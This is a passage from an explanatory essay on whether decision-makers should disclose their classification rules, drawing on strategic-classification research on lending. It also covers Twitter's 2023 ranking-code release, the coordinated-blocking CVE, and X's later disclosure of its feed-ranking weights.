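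The second set used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lent money to each other. The researchers trained Hardt and colleagues' algorithm to reproduce the site's own risk grades from six features, such as available credit and length of credit history. A simple model was right 84% of the time on data that nobody had gamed, and the algorithm was almost as accurate with a published rule. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096.

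When applicants had few examples to learn from, roughly half of the deserving ones who would have passed under the published rule failed under the hidden one. The researchers also used friendships recorded on the site to simulate what each person could learn from friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have passed with their true details, but almost all of their contacts had failed. The applicant drew the wrong conclusion from those failures, changed their details and failed too. A secret rule can therefore favour people with well-informed friends.

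The experiments simulated the gaming and used the site's grades as the "correct" answers, so the results don't show how many real loans would have gone unpaid. The main tests also assumed that applicants aim exactly for the line they infer. Real applicants might add a safety margin, which would help those who guessed slightly too low.

Hiding the rule harms the lender because the lender no longer knows how applicants will respond. If it knew that everyone believed the threshold was 640, it could lower its real threshold to 640 and cut its mistakes from 250 to 50. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a lender can learn a good rule when it knows how applicants form their guesses, but they consider that situation less realistic.

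### Repeated decisions

The problem can get worse when the lender keeps changing its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges one person after another and learns from its mistakes. When the decision-maker hides the current rule, people respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

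Suppose applicants can submit either a bank statement or a payslip. The lender has accepted only statements for years, but it discovers that they are easy to forge and switches to payslips. If it announces the change, honest applicants switch immediately. If it doesn't, they keep sending statements until payslips outweigh statements in their average. The lender wrongly refuses seven honest applicants in a row before they switch if γ = 0.9, and 69 if γ = 0.99.

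Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the lender to learn from its mistakes. Suppose the lender refuses three types of applicant, one of which deserves approval, and all three can alter their forms to look like a fourth type. If applicants know the rule and see that altering the form won't help, they leave it alone, and the lender can see which type it wrongly refused. If the rule is hidden, all three may alter their forms to look the same, and the lender can't tell which type deserved approval.

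Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In other cases, it can multiply them by about k, the largest number of different types that can make themselves look like the same type. Their learning method limits the combined increase to roughly the product of the two factors, apart from a smaller logarithmic term.

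These worst-case results apply to decision-makers that don't randomise. They assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly, that people know all the past rules, and that the lender finds out whether each decision was right. A real lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. If there are only a few possible rules, a cautious method can keep the number of mistakes roughly in line with the number of rules, however long people's memories are.

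### Partial disclosure

A lender can also reveal part of its rule, just as a company might tell job applicants which topics an interview will cover but not the questions. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues model this in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) by giving loan applicants a shared set of beliefs about which rule is in use. The lender can rule out some of the possible rules, as long as it doesn't rule out the real one.

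In one of their examples, converted to credit scores, two applicants have scores of 585 and 605, and only the second deserves a loan. The real threshold is 610, but the applicants think there is a 20% chance it is 590, a 10% chance it is 610 and a 70% chance it is 620. Approval is still worth 1, and each added point still subtracts 0.02 from the applicant's payoff.

| What the lender reveals | Applicant at 585 | Applicant at 605 |
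|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 610 | Raises score to 610 and passes | Raises score to 610 and passes |
| Nothing | Raises score to 620 and passes | Raises score to 620 and passes |
| The threshold is not 620 | Raises score to 590 and fails | Raises score to 610 and passes |

Once the applicants can rule out 620, they consider 590 twice as likely as 610. The weaker applicant can then spend 0.10 for what looks like a two-thirds chance of success, and would have to spend another 0.40 to reach 610. The stronger applicant is already above 590 and can guarantee approval by spending 0.10. Partial disclosure is the only one of the three options that gives the right result for both applicants.

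In another example, publishing the best available threshold gives the right result for 55% of applicants, while saying nothing gives the right result for everyone. Secrecy works here because applicants think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is lower than the one the lender actually uses. Weak applicants raise their scores only to that lower level and fail. The lender doesn't lie in either example, but it benefits from applicants' mistaken beliefs and must know what they are.

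Whether to publish the rules also depends on whether wrong approvals or wrong refusals matter more. For lenders that use a score and a threshold, Cohen and colleagues prove that disclosing nothing never leads to more wrong approvals than publishing the exact threshold, and that publishing it never leads to more wrong refusals than any other form of disclosure. Finding the most accurate partial disclosure can be computationally very hard, but they give an efficient method for cases where applicants consider every possible rule equally likely.

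### When secrecy could still help

These results suggest that secrecy suits a fraud filter better than a loan decision. A bank that screens card payments may care most about stopping fraud, and honest customers can usually pass without knowing the rule because they don't have to change anything. But a deserving borrower with a score of 610 has to raise it, and so needs to know that the threshold is 650.

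Secrecy also helps more if the system gives few or delayed answers, if attackers can't practise on a similar system, and if the operator can change the secret before attackers work it out. It helps little against attacks as simple as the cropped and blurred images that got past the phishing detector.

An operator may also misjudge what outsiders know. For example, a radar that masks its objective by making slightly worse choices relies on the observer not accounting for the masking. Changing the payoffs avoids this problem. When California changed what it paid power plants, traders could read the new rule but still had less to gain from gaming it.

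### Twitter's ranking code

At the end of March 2023, Twitter released part of the code that recommends posts to users, a rare case of a company publishing a rule that people had strong reasons to game. The commentary *More on Twitter and Algorithms* noted that the release lacked some details needed to recreate the whole system but let people check what the system rewarded.

On 1 April the developer Federico Andres Lois reported that groups of accounts could work together to damage another Twitter account's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking or reporting it, which any user can do. Twitter would then recommend the target's posts to fewer people. According to CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*, Lois warned that the target would have no recourse.

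The nonprofit MITRE soon listed the problem in its public catalogue of software flaws as *CVE-2023-29218* (2023). The entry describes it as a denial-of-service attack that people used in March and April 2023. Twitter replied that letting negative reactions affect the ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". MITRE added this reply in June and marked the entry as disputed, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

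Twitter had good reason to count blocks and reports, because a feed that ignored them would show people more of what they dislike. The ranking code did what its designers intended, and the attack exploited that. But a block from someone following instructions looks the same as one from someone who dislikes the account, so the number of blocks is only a proxy for how unwelcome the account is.

There is no good evidence that publishing the code increased the abuse. Twitter released the code on the last day of March, so the release can't explain any attacks earlier that month. But Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023) reports that some of Twitter's source code had already leaked, which could have helped attackers before the official release. It also quotes Lois, who saw no point in reporting the problem privately because it was "already popular knowledge".

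A Twitter user claimed on 1 April that botnets and activist groups were already using the method, but CyberScoop's report includes no data to support this. The vulnerability entry's description says that attackers had exploited the problem, but an assessment that a US cybersecurity agency added to the entry in 2025 lists exploitation as "none". Measuring the effect of publication would require counts of coordinated blocks and reports before and after the release, and none of these sources provides them.

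Attackers may not have needed the code. Anyone could guess that a service trying to show people posts they like would show fewer posts from accounts that many people block. The code confirmed this and showed how much each action counted. It also let an outsider describe the problem publicly within about a day, although Twitter did not accept that it was a flaw.

### Later releases

Twitter, now called X, replaced its ranking system and published the new one in January 2026. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes a model that predicts each user's reactions from their past behaviour and still treats blocks as a negative sign. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that the company's owner, Elon Musk, promised in July to publish all of X's code after a security review. Musk also said that outside reviewers would be able to check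 whether the public code matched the running system. The security review preserves a little secrecy, since it gives X time to fix flaws before attackers can read about them.

A much fuller release followed on 13 August. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, it included the weight X gives to each predicted reaction. X scores a post for each viewer by multiplying each reaction's weight by its probability and adding up the results. The table compares these weights with those from about December 2026 that Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's account of X's code releases.

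| Predicted reaction | August 2026 | About December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected this the next day by explaining that the weights apply to predictions, not to counts of actual likes and reports. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have much effect. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.009.

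X also said that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted. It counts only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. People who follow a link from a group chat to report a post should therefore have much less effect. An attacker could still set up accounts that behave like the target's audience and wait for the target's posts to appear in their feeds, but that would take more work.

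This defence limits who can influence the ranking, and it doesn't depend on keeping the rule secret. But the information about it comes from X's own description of its code, and Antipov reports no test of it against a coordinated attack. The new system may have these limits for reasons unrelated to the 2023 complaint, since none of these accounts links the two.

In August, X began testing a tool that lets some users see whether it has restricted their posts. Hutchinson (2026) reported the tool alongside the code release in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. It could partly address Lois's complaint about recourse, because users who can see a restriction have something specific to challenge. Antipov describes the tool as a monthly summary of the labels X has applied, so it might not reveal a lower ranking caused by predicted blocks.

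X has kept changing its rule in public. Mick reports that it raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and December. The weight on likes also rose, so the penalty, measured in likes, fell from about 86 to 79. The newer code has labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this was switched on.

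The weights give people an obvious reason to post such bait. In August, a predicted copied link was worth 40 times as much as a predicted like. Mick says the later code refers to a check for posts that ask people to copy the link. But people may have been posting such bait before X published the weights, so the new checks don't show that publication made it more common.
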